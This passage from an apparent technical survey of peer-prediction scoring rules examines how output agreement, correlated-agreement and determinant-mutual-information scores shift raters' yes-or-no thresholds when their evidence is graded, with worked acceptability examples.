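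The construction starts from beliefs instead of signals. With *n* options, the scorer divides the range of probabilities that the item is good into *n* equal bins. If *n* is 5, the bins run from 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and so on. Because the probability rises with the signal, each bin corresponds to an interval of signals, though these intervals may differ in width. Miller and colleagues explain that the bins have to be equal in belief because equally spaced signals can imply unequally spaced beliefs. For example, signals of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 might mean a 20%, 30% and 35% chance that the item is good. A rater at 0.5 is then closer in belief to a rater at 0.6 than to one at 0.4.

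When a rater reports a bin, the scorer treats the bin's midpoint as the rater's belief. The scorer uses that belief to calculate the probability of each possible peer report, assuming the peer reports honestly, and then scores the rater by the quadratic rule.

To see why the scoring rewards honesty, let P_G and P_B be the lists of probabilities for the peer's report when the item is good and when it is bad. A rater who thinks the item is good with probability *b* expects the peer's report to follow b · P_G + (1 − b) · P_B. The forecasts of two raters with beliefs b and b′ are therefore |b − b′| times as far apart as P_G and P_B, and the distance between P_G and P_B is the same for all raters. So the midpoint closest to the rater's belief about the item also gives the closest forecast of the peer's report.

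The last step uses a property of the quadratic rule that Miller and colleagues take from work by Daniel Friedman. Of any two forecasts, the one closer to the rater's real belief has the higher expected score. A strictly proper rule guarantees only that the exact belief has the highest expected score, which doesn't settle what the rater will pick when that belief isn't on the form. Miller and colleagues note that the logarithmic rule lacks Friedman's property whatever measure of distance is used. With the quadratic rule, the rater picks the midpoint nearest their belief, which is the midpoint of the bin that contains it.

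With two options, the bins meet at 0.5, so the construction as stated gives the designer no choice of threshold. The designer can get a threshold of 0.8 by offering five options and counting only the top bin, which starts at 0.8, as H.

A designer who wants a two-option form and a threshold of 0.8 can adapt the idea. Miller and colleagues say in a footnote that their construction is not the only one that may work. The two beliefs used for scoring only need to be equally far from 0.8. For example, the scorer could treat L as a belief of 0.6 and H as a belief of 1. The forecasts for the peer's H are then 0.232 and 0.36, with a midpoint of 0.296, the same cutoff as before. These forecasts describe the raters poorly, since those who report L are on average only 40% sure that the item is acceptable, but they put the border in the right place. With the same two forecasts, the logarithmic rule would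 put it at 0.79.

It has been possible to work out how to score a yes-or-no threshold since the first paper on peer prediction. Later work mostly went back to assuming that each signal has its own report. Frongillo and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their study of richer signals is new, and they do not cite Proposition 3.

### A map of beliefs

Frongillo and Witkowski (2017), in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*, give a general account of what payment tables can do. They consider methods that score each item separately and are *minimal*, meaning that raters submit only a report. For any such method, they map all the beliefs a rater could hold about the peer's report and label each belief with the report that would earn the most.

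With two reports, the map is a line from p = 0 to p = 1, divided at c. With three, it is a triangle in which each corner stands for certainty about one report and the borders between regions are straight lines. Frongillo and Witkowski prove that the regions always form a *power diagram*, which divides space around a set of weighted points, one for each report. Each belief belongs to the point for which the squared distance minus the weight is smallest. They also prove the converse, that every power diagram comes from some payment table. No payment table can therefore produce regions with curved borders or dents.

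The quadratic score is the simplest case. Its points are the forecasts themselves and its weights are equal, so each belief belongs to the nearest forecast. In the acceptability example, the border is therefore 0.248, halfway between 0.168 and 0.328. The repaired score keeps the same two points but changes the weights, which moves the border to 0.296. The scorer could do this by subtracting a small fixed amount from the score for every H.

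Frongillo and Witkowski show that the safest border is halfway between the two beliefs if raters hold only those two. A border at 0.248 lets the scorer misjudge the beliefs by up to 0.08 on either side before honesty stops earning the higher expected score, and no other border leaves as much room on both sides. This advice fails with graded evidence. Raters' beliefs then run continuously from 0.04 to 0.36, so some raters are always at the border, and its position only determines which ones. The halfway border, the most robust choice in the binary-signal model, leads raters whose evidence is between 0.65 and 0.8 to disobey.

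Two further results limit the designer's choices. First, every minimal method that scores items one at a time can be written as Miller and colleagues' method with some proper scoring rule, although the "forecasts" it uses may not be real probabilities. Second, if all the regions meet at a point inside the map, they determine the table except for the scale of the payments and amounts that depend only on the peer's report. For yes-or-no reports, a designer who has chosen c therefore has no other way to influence what raters report.

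The scale of the payments still affects effort. Frongillo and Witkowski show how to find the payment table that gives raters the most reason to look at the item when payments must stay between zero and some maximum. For a cutoff of 0.296 and a maximum of $1, that table is the scheme above, which pays $1 for a matching H and 42 cents for a matching L. Its gain of 0.9 cents is therefore the largest possible with that cutoff and maximum.

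### More than two types of item

Miller and colleagues call it an open question whether honest coarse reports are possible in more complex settings. Their proof requires that raters with similar signals hold similar beliefs about the item, and that raters with similar beliefs make similar forecasts of the peer's report. With two types, both conditions follow from the likelihood-ratio property and the fact that the forecasts lie on a straight line between P_B and P_G. With more types, the forecasts can follow a curve, and the nearest midpoint may no longer be the right one.

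For yes-or-no reports, the indifference condition resolves much of this question. Its derivation allows any number of types, and the normal example of Frongillo and colleagues has infinitely many. Suppose the types can be ordered from worst to best and the likelihood-ratio property holds for every pair. Then a higher signal always makes an H from the peer more likely, and the scorer can pick any threshold τ with signals on both sides and set c to 1 − G(τ).

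The ticket version suggests how to extend this to forms with more options, though this extension is again an original argument. If the form has three grades, with thresholds at 0.5 and 0.8, the scorer offers one ticket for each threshold, which pays 1 if the peer's grade is above that threshold. In the acceptability example, the tickets cost 0.5 and 0.296. A rater who gives the lowest grade buys neither ticket, one who gives the middle grade buys the first, and one who gives the top grade buys both. Each ticket is worth its price only to raters whose signal is above its threshold, so a rater with a signal of 0.7 buys only the first ticket and therefore gives the middle grade. The same argument works for any number of grades, provided a higher signal always raises the chance that the peer is above each threshold.

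This covers evidence that can be ordered along a single line, which is only part of what Miller and colleagues left open. Neither of the later papers covers all of it either. Frongillo and Witkowski assume that each signal has its own report, and Frongillo and colleagues leave signals without a natural order to future work.

In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023) study an expert whose pay depends on data that the payer collects independently. They prove that payments can separate two beliefs only if the beliefs imply different probabilities for those data. In their main example, a regulator asks a drug company what share of patients a new drug helps. If the regulator can test the drug on only one patient, it can get the company to reveal its average estimate of the share, but nothing about how uncertain the company is. With a second patient, the regulator can also elicit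 the variance, but no finite number of patients is enough to elicit the median.

Peer prediction scores a rater against a peer's report. One rater may be sure that an item is controversial and that half of all raters will pass it. Another may think it equally likely that everyone will pass the item and that no one will. Both give a single peer a 0.5 probability of passing it, so no payment table with a single peer can give the first rater a reason to report H and the second a reason to report L. With two peers, the scorer could tell the raters apart, because the first expects the peers to agree only half the time and the second expects them always to agree. Frongillo and Witkowski note that their geometry extends to several peers, on a larger map that includes beliefs about combinations of reports.

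### What the scorer must know

To set the price of the ticket, the scorer needs only 1 − G(τ), not the full prior that the original method requires, but this one number is hard to obtain from past ratings. To estimate the prior from such ratings, Miller and colleagues would sort products into types by the share of raters who gave a high rating, and count how common each type is. In the acceptability example, a scorer could learn from records of H and L that a peer reports H 32.8% of the time after an H and 16.8% of the time after an L, but these are the two averages that lead to the wrong cutoff. The records don't show what a rater at 0.8 believed, because that rater's H or L looks the same as one from a rater far from 0.8.

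Ratings collected under two slightly different thresholds would help. Lowering the threshold a little adds new H reports, all from raters near the boundary, and the scorer could count how often their peers also reported H. But this works only if the raters followed both thresholds, which is what the payments are supposed to make them do.

An error in the scorer's assumptions can move the border a long way. Suppose 60% of the items are acceptable instead of 50%, and the raters know this but the scorer doesn't. The distribution of evidence is the same as before for both acceptable and unacceptable items, and raters are still told to report H when they are at least 80% sure. Because acceptable items are more common, a rater now reaches 80% at an evidence level of about 0.73. Peers who follow the instruction pass 47% of acceptable items and 7% of unacceptable ones. A rater who is exactly 80%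 sure expects an H from the peer with probability 0.39, but the ticket still costs 0.296. The ticket is now worth buying for anyone more than 56% sure that the item is acceptable.

Differences between raters cause similar trouble. Miller and colleagues say that when some raters are systematically harsher than others, the scorer has to model each kind of rater separately. With a yes-or-no threshold, the right ticket price depends on the peer. A harsh peer reports H less often, so the ticket should cost less.

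A better scoring table doesn't remove the scorer's need for information about raters' beliefs. Radanovic and Faltings (2017), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, build on the result that without such information, no minimal method (one that asks raters only for a verdict) can make honesty an equilibrium if it scores items one at a time. Under such a method, the number of dishonest reports must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of raters, and they describe a method that achieves this rate on average. The scorer can instead ask raters for more than a verdict, or use their reports on other items to work out how common each answer is.

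## Paying raters for agreeing with each other

Plain matching, usually called *output agreement*, pays a rater 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It goes back to a 2004 computer game by Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish in which players labelled images. The scorer needs two reports on the same item and no prior or other information.

In the binary-signal model, honesty is an equilibrium under output agreement if a rater, whether they saw H or L, thinks the peer probably saw the same signal. Frongillo and colleagues call this condition *strong diagonalization*. It fails in Lehmann's example of the Iberian lynx, where the rater doubts that anyone else will recognise the animal. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) conclude that output agreement elicits common knowledge, meaning what every rater knows and knows the others to know, rather than the truth as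 such.

In the acceptability example, strong diagonalization holds for thresholds between about 0.35 and 0.65. (The figures for this example are again an original calculation.) At a threshold of 0.5, a rater who saw H assigns a probability of 0.625 to a peer having seen H, and a rater who saw L assigns the same probability to a peer having seen L. At 0.8 the condition fails because H is too rare. A designer who trusted the binary-signal model would therefore reject 0.8 but still expect that they could choose any threshold between 0.35 and 0.65.

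### Which thresholds are equilibria

With graded evidence, almost none of that choice is left, because a boundary rater must be indifferent between the two reports. For output agreement this condition, from the previous section, is Theorem 1 of Frongillo and colleagues, who posted their analysis in March 2025 and revised it a year later:

G(τ) = ½.

Suppose also that, as a rater's signal rises, the probability that a peer reports L crosses ½ only once, from above to below (the *single-crossing condition*). Then no rater can gain by switching to any other reporting rule, even one that reports H only for a middle band of signals.

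When a threshold is not an equilibrium, G also gives the size of the temptation to depart from it. If one rater raises their own threshold slightly above τ while the others stay put, that rater's expected pay changes at the rate f(τ)(2G(τ) − 1), where f(τ) is the density of signals at τ. In the acceptability example this density is 1 and

G(τ) = 2τ − 3τ² + 2τ³,

which equals ½ only at τ = 0.5. At a threshold of 0.55, G is 0.525, so a rater earns more by being a little stricter than the others.

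The normally distributed signals from the previous section behave the same way. In the general form of this *Gaussian model*, a rater's signal is *a*Z + *b*Zᵢ, where Z is the shared quality, Zᵢ is the rater's private noise, and *a* and *b* set their weights. Two raters' signals have the correlation ρ = a²/(a² + b²), and a rater with signal *x* expects the peer's signal to be ρ*x*, which is closer to the average of 0. So at any positive threshold, not only the 0.1 of the earlier example, a boundary rater expects the peer's signal to be below the threshold.

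In the Gaussian model, 0 is the only finite threshold with even odds. The two infinite thresholds, +∞ (everyone reports L) and −∞ (everyone reports H), are always equilibria. In the acceptability example, where signals run from 0 to 1, the corresponding equilibria are thresholds of 1 (everyone reports L) and 0 (everyone reports H). At either one, raters receive the full payment every time, compared with 62.5% of the time at the informative threshold of 0.5.

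### How the threshold drifts

A designer rarely knows the distribution of signals exactly, so the announced threshold will usually miss the equilibrium by a little. Frongillo and colleagues ask what happens next. In their *best-response dynamics*, all raters start at the announced threshold. At each step, a small random fraction Δt of them switches to τ̂, the threshold that earns the most against the current one, and the rest keep theirs. The average threshold is then

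τ(t + Δt) = Δt · τ̂(t) + (1 − Δt) · τ(t).

As the steps get smaller, this becomes dτ/dt = τ̂ − τ, so the threshold keeps moving toward the current best reply. Each rater revises about once per unit of time.

By Theorem 2, an equilibrium is unstable if G is rising there and stable if G is falling, provided a higher signal always makes a peer's L less likely. Suppose G is rising and the threshold slips slightly above the equilibrium. G is now above ½, so a rater whose signal is at the threshold thinks the peer will probably report L and prefers L too. The best reply is then an even higher threshold, further from the equilibrium. Similarly, if the threshold slips below the equilibrium, the best reply is an even lower one.

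G usually rises, at least at the extremes, because a rater with a very high signal expects almost all other raters' signals to be lower. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if G is below ½ for all sufficiently low signals and above ½ for all sufficiently high ones, then at least one finite equilibrium is unstable and both uninformative equilibria are stable.

In the Gaussian model, a rater is indifferent when the signal they expect from the peer, ρ*x*, equals the threshold τ. The best reply to τ is therefore a threshold of τ/ρ. When quality and noise contribute equally to the signal, ρ is ½ and the best reply is twice the current threshold. A threshold that starts at 0.1 then grows exponentially and exceeds 3 after about 3.4 units of time, at which point raters pass fewer than 2 items in 100. With better evidence, at ρ = 0.9, the threshold grows nine times more slowly but still reaches the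 same level.

The acceptability example gets there in three rounds if all raters revise at once. Suppose the designer announces 0.55 and pays $1 for a match:

| | Threshold in use | Items passed per 100 | How often two raters agree | Kappa | What one rater gains per item by switching to the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 45 | 63% | 0.25 | 0.1 cents |
| Round 1 | 0.60 | 40 | 64% | 0.24 | 0.6 cents |
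| Round 2 | 0.71 | 29 | 67% | 0.21 | 3.7 cents |
| Round 3 | everyone reports L | 0 | 100% | undefined | nothing |

The distance from 0.5 roughly doubles each round. Even a start at 0.501 leads everyone to report L after nine rounds, and a start just below 0.5 leads everyone to report H. The raters' pay and rate of agreement both rise throughout, so a designer who watched only agreement would think the raters were improving. Golden questions, which test only near-certain items, wouldn't reveal the drift before the last round either.

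If the designer announces 0.8, everyone should report L in the first round, because above a threshold of about 0.71, even a rater who is certain the item is acceptable expects the peer to reject it.

### Other fixed payment tables

Changing the payments moves the equilibrium, but the argument behind Theorem 2 still works for any cutoff *c*, with 1 − *c* in place of ½. In the acceptability example, the slope of G is 2 − 6τ + 6τ², which is never less than ½. So G rises everywhere, and no fixed payment table that compares a rater with a single peer can have a stable informative threshold.

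This includes the repaired table with a cutoff of 0.296, which makes 0.8 an equilibrium. If all raters revise at once, a small error near 0.8 more than quadruples in each round. A threshold that starts at 0.79 falls to 0.76, 0.65 and 0.38, and then everyone reports H. One that starts at 0.81 rises to 0.84, and then everyone reports L. An error by the scorer has the same effect. If the scorer sets the cutoff at 0.290 instead of 0.296, the equilibrium moves to about 0.806, and raters who start at 0.8 drift further below it.

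### Evidence that comes in clusters or steps

Some kinds of evidence do have stable informative equilibria. Frongillo and colleagues study items that fall into two groups, centred at −1 and 1, with all raters' signals for an item scattered around its group's centre. If the scatter is small enough, G decreases between the groups. A rater whose signal moves from just below 0 to just above it changes their mind about which group the item belongs to, and so about where the peer's signal is likely to be. The threshold 0 is then stable under output agreement.

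A direct calculation from their model shows that this happens once the centres are more than about 1.75 standard deviations apart. If the scatter has a variance of ½, any threshold that starts between −0.98 and 0.98 drifts to 0. With three groups, centred at −2, 0 and 2, Frongillo and colleagues find two stable thresholds, at about −1 and 1, when the scatter is small. A teacher could then decide whether H should mean the top group or the top two. The researchers compare this to the binary-signal model because the group has in effect become the signal.

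Here the payments can give the designer some choice of threshold. In the two-group example with a variance of ½, G decreases as the threshold τ rises from about −0.45 to 0.45. A designer who knows G could make any threshold in that range a stable equilibrium by setting *c* to 1 − G(τ). But Frongillo and colleagues note that designers can't control whether the evidence forms groups and often can't tell whether it does.

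Stable equilibria can also exist when raters can distinguish only a limited number of evidence levels. Frongillo and colleagues assume that the levels have an order, so that a rater at a higher level expects a higher level from the peer. If a threshold lies between two adjacent levels, and raters just below it strictly prefer L while raters just above it strictly prefer H, the equilibrium is stable, because a small change in the others' behaviour can't reverse a strict preference. Equilibria in which raters at one level randomise between H and L are unstable. The two uninformative equilibria are always stable.

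Whether an informative threshold is stable can depend, rather arbitrarily, on whether the number of levels is even or odd. In a version of the Gaussian model with equally common levels and noisy evidence, an even number of levels gives one stable informative threshold, in the middle, and an odd number gives none. The acceptability example has the same pattern. With ten levels, a threshold of 0.5 is stable as long as fewer than a quarter of the raters at the level just above it switch to L. With five levels, 0.5 falls in the middle of a level, and the nearest available threshold is 0.6. That threshold is unstable because a rater at the level just above it expects a peer to report H with probability 0.496, and so does better by reporting L.

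The stability that binary signals provide fades gradually as raters learn to see finer differences in the evidence. With ten levels of evidence, raters' threshold can rise by about 0.025 before it keeps rising on its own, and with a hundred levels by only about 0.0025.

### Agreeing on comparisons instead of verdicts

Output agreement fails near the threshold because a rater whose signal falls there cannot be confident that a peer's signal is on the same side. Comparing items avoids this problem. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) have each rater rank several items and pay the rater for every pair that a peer puts in the same order. A rater may have any amount of private evidence about each item but reports only the ranking.

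Take a rater in the acceptability example whose signals for two items are s₁ and s₂, with s₁ the higher. The probability that the peer's signals are in the same order is

½ + (s₁ − s₂)/3.

For signals of 0.81 and 0.79 this is 0.507, just above one half. The rater does better by ranking the two items honestly, however close they are.

The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that nothing distinguishes the items before raters see their evidence, and that evidence is more likely to match the true order than to reverse it. The Gaussian model meets both conditions, even if some raters are noisier than others. Under these conditions, if a rater's peers are honest, ranking honestly gives the rater a better chance of reaching any given level of pay than ranking dishonestly, so honesty is also the best choice for raters who dislike risk. But raters can still agree perfectly without looking at the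 items if they can coordinate on the labels, for instance by ranking the items in the order of their file names. A ranking also doesn't show how many of the items are good enough to pass, so it doesn't answer the designer's original question.

### Earlier studies of raters who learn

Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, asked a similar question about the binary-signal model and its extensions to a few more signals. In their simulations, each member of a large population follows one of a few strategies. For binary signals, these are reporting truthfully, always reporting 0 and always reporting 1. A strategy spreads at a rate proportional to how much more it earns than the average. They measured the *basin of attraction* of truthful reporting, the set of starting populations that end up truthful.

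Under output agreement, raters could all end up always reporting 0 or always reporting 1, even when at least half of them started out truthful. One of the paper's examples has two equally common types of item, and raters see the right signal 80% of the time for one type and 90% for the other. Suppose each rater either reports truthfully or always reports the more common signal. Truthful raters match a truthful peer 75% of the time, and constant raters match one 55% of the time. When the peer is a constant rater, truthful raters match 55% of the time and constant raters always match. By this arithmetic, truthful reporting spreads only if more than about 69% of raters start out truthful.

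They also fitted models to 325,523 peer assessments by students in 17 online courses. For each of 104 questions, they started the simulation from 100 random populations. Output agreement and Miller and colleagues' score were much less robust than scores that compare reports across several items. Jurca and Faltings' method for removing uninformative equilibria also did badly in separate simulations with two signals. Under their method, always giving the same report is no longer an equilibrium, but the population still settled very close to it.

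These results are somewhat more favorable to output agreement than those of Frongillo and colleagues. Honesty has a basin of some size in many of the simulations, whereas in the Gaussian model the basin of the informative threshold is the single point 0. The results differ because, in the simulations with binary signals, a rater who gives up honesty has to switch to the same report for every item, which lowers their score a lot when most others are honest. A rater with graded evidence can start by changing only a few doubtful verdicts. Shnayder and colleagues also had to assume that the students' grades were what they had observed, so their data couldn't be used to detect drift in what a grade meant.

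Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, used proof instead of simulation. In their setting, two raters judge a long sequence of items and receive a binary signal about each one. In each round, a rater earns 1 for matching the peer's report on the current item and loses 1 for matching the peer's report on the previous item. This score is a form of *Correlated Agreement*, and it removes the reward for always giving the same report.

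Researchers often model learning by assuming *no regret*, meaning that in the long run a rater earns on average at least as much as any one fixed strategy would have. Feng and colleagues prove that this assumption is too weak to ensure honesty under any score computed from a fixed number of recent rounds. Two raters can agree on a sequence of reports that ignores their signals and still have no regret.

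The positive result covers raters who choose between strategies only by what each strategy would have earned so far. If both raters have built up large rewards for honesty, both become more likely to be honest, which increases those rewards further. Eventually both raters always report honestly, or both always report the opposite of what they saw.

Sergey Alexeev found a gap in the original proof. The revised theorem also requires that a rater's probability of trying an inferior strategy shrinks fast enough as the best strategy's lead grows. Without this condition, the probability of honesty (or of swapping the labels) still tends to 1, but the proof doesn't rule out occasional lapses that continue forever. The simulations in the paper are weaker evidence. The signal probabilities that Feng and colleagues listed add up to 1.2, and those that the code used break one of the theorem's assumptions.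 The published measure of convergence also counts raters who settle on an uninformative strategy.

Neither study lets raters move a threshold. Feng and colleagues' theorem therefore can't rule out that raters remain "honest" in its sense while the meaning of H changes.

### How far the drift is an assumption

Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge that their equation simplifies by treating every rater as using the average threshold, even when only some have revised and thresholds differ. This matters little for output agreement. If every peer's threshold is at least 0.55, a peer is no more likely to report H than if every threshold were exactly 0.55, so a rater who revises will choose a threshold of at least 0.60. Once everyone has revised, the next thresholds chosen are at least 0.71, and after that everyone reports L. The order and timing of the revisions affect only how quickly this happens.

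The assumption that raters revise at all is stronger. They need to know roughly how often others report H, and Frongillo and colleagues assume that the scorer publishes such results. Raters must also care about very small gains. At the start of the acceptability example, the best reply earns only about 0.13 cents more per item than following the instruction, while luck moves the pay for a single item by about 48 cents. A rater who only compared total earnings under the two thresholds would need more than 100,000 items to notice the difference. But a rater could still reason that doubtful items are safer to reject, and the gain becomes much larger as others drift.

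Raters who follow instructions regardless of pay can stabilize the threshold, but only if there are many of them. If 70% of raters keep their threshold at 0.55, the others settle at about 0.70. If only 60% do, the others end up always reporting L. Frongillo and colleagues suspect that raters who make little effort would be the most likely to move the threshold, since careful raters have better evidence about what their peers saw.

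Other models of how people reason about a game can give different results. Waggoner and Chen study a process in which players infer what others will answer. For questions about an average, it converges to the equilibrium in which players report their common knowledge, but for other types of question it may not converge. That raters revise their answers is less of an assumption for language models, because training on a peer-prediction score, as Qiu and colleagues propose, repeatedly adjusts a model toward whatever scores higher. For paid human raters, the payments determine the direction of the drift, but its speed has to be measured.

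## Scores that correct for how common an answer is

Under output agreement, raters with doubtful items do best to give the more common answer, which makes that answer more common still. Several later scores break this loop by not paying for agreement that could have been expected anyway. In the binary-signal model each comes with a proof of honesty. With graded evidence these scores do stop the slide into unanimity, but they pull raters toward a threshold that the designer did not choose. (The figures for the acceptability example and the results on items of two types are original calculations.)

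### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, studied online workers who can answer without doing the work. In their model, a worker who makes an effort is usually right about an item, and one who doesn't is guessing. If two workers both call an item good, the scorer can't tell whether they looked at it or always say "good". With several items, the scorer can check how often their answers would match anyway.

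In the version that Frongillo and colleagues analyse, a rater's score for an item is

1[rᵢ = rⱼ] − 1[rᵢ = rₖ],

where rᵢ is the rater's report, rⱼ is the peer's report on the same item, and rₖ is the peer's report on another item, which the rater has not judged. Each bracket counts as 1 if the reports match and 0 if they don't. Raters who always report H match both times and score zero.

On average, the score is *a* − *c*, the rate at which two raters agree minus the rate at which they would agree by chance. This is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. In the acceptability example with a threshold of 0.8, two raters agree on 73.1% of items and would agree on 68% by chance. At a dollar per point, each earns about 5.1 cents per item, and kappa is 0.051/0.32 = 0.16.

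Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give a short proof for binary signals. In their example, each rater sees H 55% of the time, and both see H 40% of the time. If the signals were unrelated, both would see H only 30.25% of the time, so this pair of signals has an excess of 0.0975. The pair L and L has the same excess, and each of the two mixed pairs has an excess of −0.0975. The expected score is the sum of the excesses over the signal pairs for which the two reports match. Honest reports match for exactly the two pairs with a positive excess, so they score 0.195, and no other strategies can score higher. Constant reports match for all four pairs, so the excesses cancel out and the score is zero.

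Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the only other way for the raters to score as high is for both to swap H and L. The scorer needs three items and has to know that the signals are positively correlated, but doesn't need to know the prior. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove a similar result for raters who differ in ability and also choose how much effort to make. They add that honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium if every item has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted rater who reports honestly and is right more than half the time. The scorer doesn't have to know which raters are the trusted ones.

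### The base rate becomes the threshold

Let π be the share of all items that peers mark H and, as before, let *p* be the probability that the peer marks this item H. A rater expects a score of *p* − π from reporting H and π − *p* from reporting L, so H is the better report when *p* is above π. This cutoff varies with how often peers mark items H, while the cutoff under output agreement is fixed at ½.

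A boundary rater must be indifferent, so a threshold equilibrium requires

G(τ) = F(τ).

In other words, a rater whose signal is exactly at the threshold must think that a peer's signal for this item is as likely to be below the threshold as a signal for any random item. Frongillo and colleagues prove this, and show that the condition is also sufficient if p − π changes sign only once as the signal rises. In the acceptability example,

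G(τ) − F(τ) = τ(1 − τ)(1 − 2τ),

which is zero only at 0.5 and at the two uninformative thresholds, 0 and 1.

The equilibrium is 0.5 because half of the items are acceptable. Suppose more generally that a share *q* of items is acceptable, and that peers pass a share h₁ of the acceptable items and h₀ of the others. If raters' signals are related only through the item's type, a rater who thinks the item is acceptable with probability *s* has

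p = s·h₁ + (1 − s)·h₀ and π = q·h₁ + (1 − q)·h₀,

so

p − π = (s − q)(h₁ − h₀).

As long as peers pass acceptable items more often than unacceptable ones, this is positive exactly when s is above q. A rater should therefore report H whenever their own probability that the item is acceptable exceeds the base rate. The peers' threshold affects how much the rater gains, but not which report is better.

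If the designer announces a threshold of 0.8, a rater's best reply is to switch straight to 0.5. A rater at 0.79 who obeys and reports L expects to lose 9 cents, while reporting H would earn 9 cents. If one rater switches to 0.5 while the others obey, that rater's average pay rises from 5.1 to 8 cents per item. If everyone switches, they all earn 12.5 cents. The best reply is 0.5 whatever threshold the others use, so obedient raters don't hold the others back as they can under output agreement.

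If a designer considers passing a bad item four times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the change raises harm from 40 to 62.5 units per 100 items. Rejecting every item without looking would cause 50 units.

The same thing happens when raters look for something rare. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and raters should flag a reply if it is more likely harmful than not. With evidence as strong as in the acceptability example, they would flag about 3 replies in 100. Under this score, they do better by flagging any reply that is more than 10% likely to be harmful. They would then flag 30 replies in 100, of which 7 or 8 are harmful. A 10% threshold is right if missing a harmful reply is nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one, but the score sets that threshold whether or not it suits the designer's purpose.

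Changing the mix of items doesn't help. A rater's probability is above the base rate exactly when the evidence is more typical of acceptable items than of unacceptable ones. Adding many good items to the pool raises the base rate, but it also raises the rater's probability for every item, and the same evidence leads to the same report.

A fixed bonus for one of the answers can move the threshold. In the acceptability example, paying an extra 16.8 cents for every L makes 0.7 an equilibrium, and if raters revise their thresholds gradually, they return to it after a small disturbance. Such bonuses can produce any stable threshold between about 0.21 and 0.79. A bonus can also make the announced threshold of 0.8 an equilibrium, but not a stable one. If raters' thresholds fall slightly below 0.8, they settle near 0.78, and if they rise slightly above it, raters end up always reporting L.

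To set the bonus, the designer must know the base rate and how well raters tell good items from bad, neither of which the original score requires. The bonus also makes "everyone reports L" stable again and shrinks the reward for looking at the items. With the bonus, a rater who follows the threshold of 0.7 earns only 3.8 cents more per item than one who always reports L, compared with 12.5 cents more at a threshold of 0.5 without it.

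### Choosing judges by kappa

Kappa divides a − c by 1 − c, which weakens the pull toward the base rate but doesn't remove it. Suppose human raters in the acceptability example use a threshold of 0.8, and a developer picks the AI judge with the highest kappa against one of them. If all the candidates have evidence as good as the humans' and differ only in their thresholds, the developer will pick a judge with a threshold of 0.67, which gets a kappa of 0.178. A judge with the humans' threshold of 0.8 would get only 0.16.

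In this example, if the reference rater's threshold is t, with odds t/(1 − t), the threshold that maximises kappa has the square root of those odds. A threshold of 0.8 has odds of 4, so the best-scoring judge's threshold has odds of 2, which is a threshold of about 0.67. If the developer then used this judge as the reference for choosing the next one, the next judge's threshold would be about 0.59, and further rounds would move it towards 0.5.

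### Determinant mutual information

A score can also measure how strongly two raters' reports are related over a whole batch. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, does this with a quantity called *determinant mutual information* (DMI). The simplest version for yes-or-no reports uses four items:

1. The scorer splits the items into two pairs.
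2. For each pair, the scorer gives +1 if both raters pass the same item and reject the other, and −1 if each rater passes the item that the other rejects. If either rater gives both items the same verdict, the pair gets 0.
3. The rater's score is the product of the two numbers.

With more items, the scorer splits them into two groups and counts the four combinations of reports in each group. The determinant for a group is

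n(HH) · n(LL) − n(HL) · n(LH),

and the score is again the product of the two determinants. If there are several peers, the scorer adds up the scores against each of them. In Kong's illustration with eleven items, the determinants are −6 and −4, so the payment is 24, even though the raters tend to disagree. Because of the multiplication, steady disagreement pays as well as steady agreement, and the scorer doesn't need to know whether raters have similar or opposite tastes.

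For yes-or-no reports, the expected determinant is proportional to the covariance between the two raters' reports, so the expected score is proportional to the square of that covariance. A rater who sees only H or L can't increase the size of the covariance by distorting the signal. Honest reporting therefore maximizes the rater's expected score whatever the peers do, a property called *dominant truthfulness*.

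The proof assumes that the items look alike before anyone judges them and that each rater applies the same rule to every item. It requires twice as many items as answer options. Shannon's mutual information, the usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another, would also reward honesty. But *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that no fixed number of items gives an exact unbiased estimate of it, while such an estimate exists for the squared determinant.

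For raters who use thresholds, Frongillo and colleagues derive the same equilibrium condition as before, G(τ) = F(τ). Their result compares each threshold only with other thresholds. With two types of item, the covariance is

q(1 − q) · (h₁ − h₀ for the rater) · (h₁ − h₀ for the peer).

The rater can influence only the difference between their own pass rates on acceptable and unacceptable items. In the acceptability example, this difference is 0.32 at a threshold of 0.8 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at a threshold of 0.5, so the best threshold is again the base rate.

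The four-item version gives raters a weak incentive. Raters who follow the threshold of 0.8 average 0.0026 points per batch, and more than 98% of batches score exactly zero. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* mentions a later family of scores, *volume mutual information*, designed partly to strengthen incentives for effort.

Kong also proposes using DMI to rank raters without knowing the correct answers. If there are at least three informative raters, and their reports are independent given the truth, differences in expected score are proportional to differences in quality. Quality here is the squared determinant of the joint distribution matrix of a rater's reports and the truth. With graded evidence, a rater who follows an instruction to use a cutoff of 0.8 has only 41% of the quality score of an equally perceptive rater who ignores the instruction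 and uses 0.5.

### Raters who see the whole batch first

Students, crowdworkers and conference reviewers often see all their items before judging any of them. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, points out that they may then let their verdict on one item depend on the others, for instance to avoid rejecting every paper in the batch. He proves that with binary signals, honesty is still a best reply for such raters, provided each peer applies the same rule to every item.

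The proof depends on exact ties. Suppose a rater sees H, L, L and L. An honest report is certain to score zero, because the verdicts on the last two items are the same. If the rater changes the final L to H, the second pair can score +1 or −1 with equal probability, because the rater has the same evidence about both items. The expected score is still zero, so the rater has no reason to lie.

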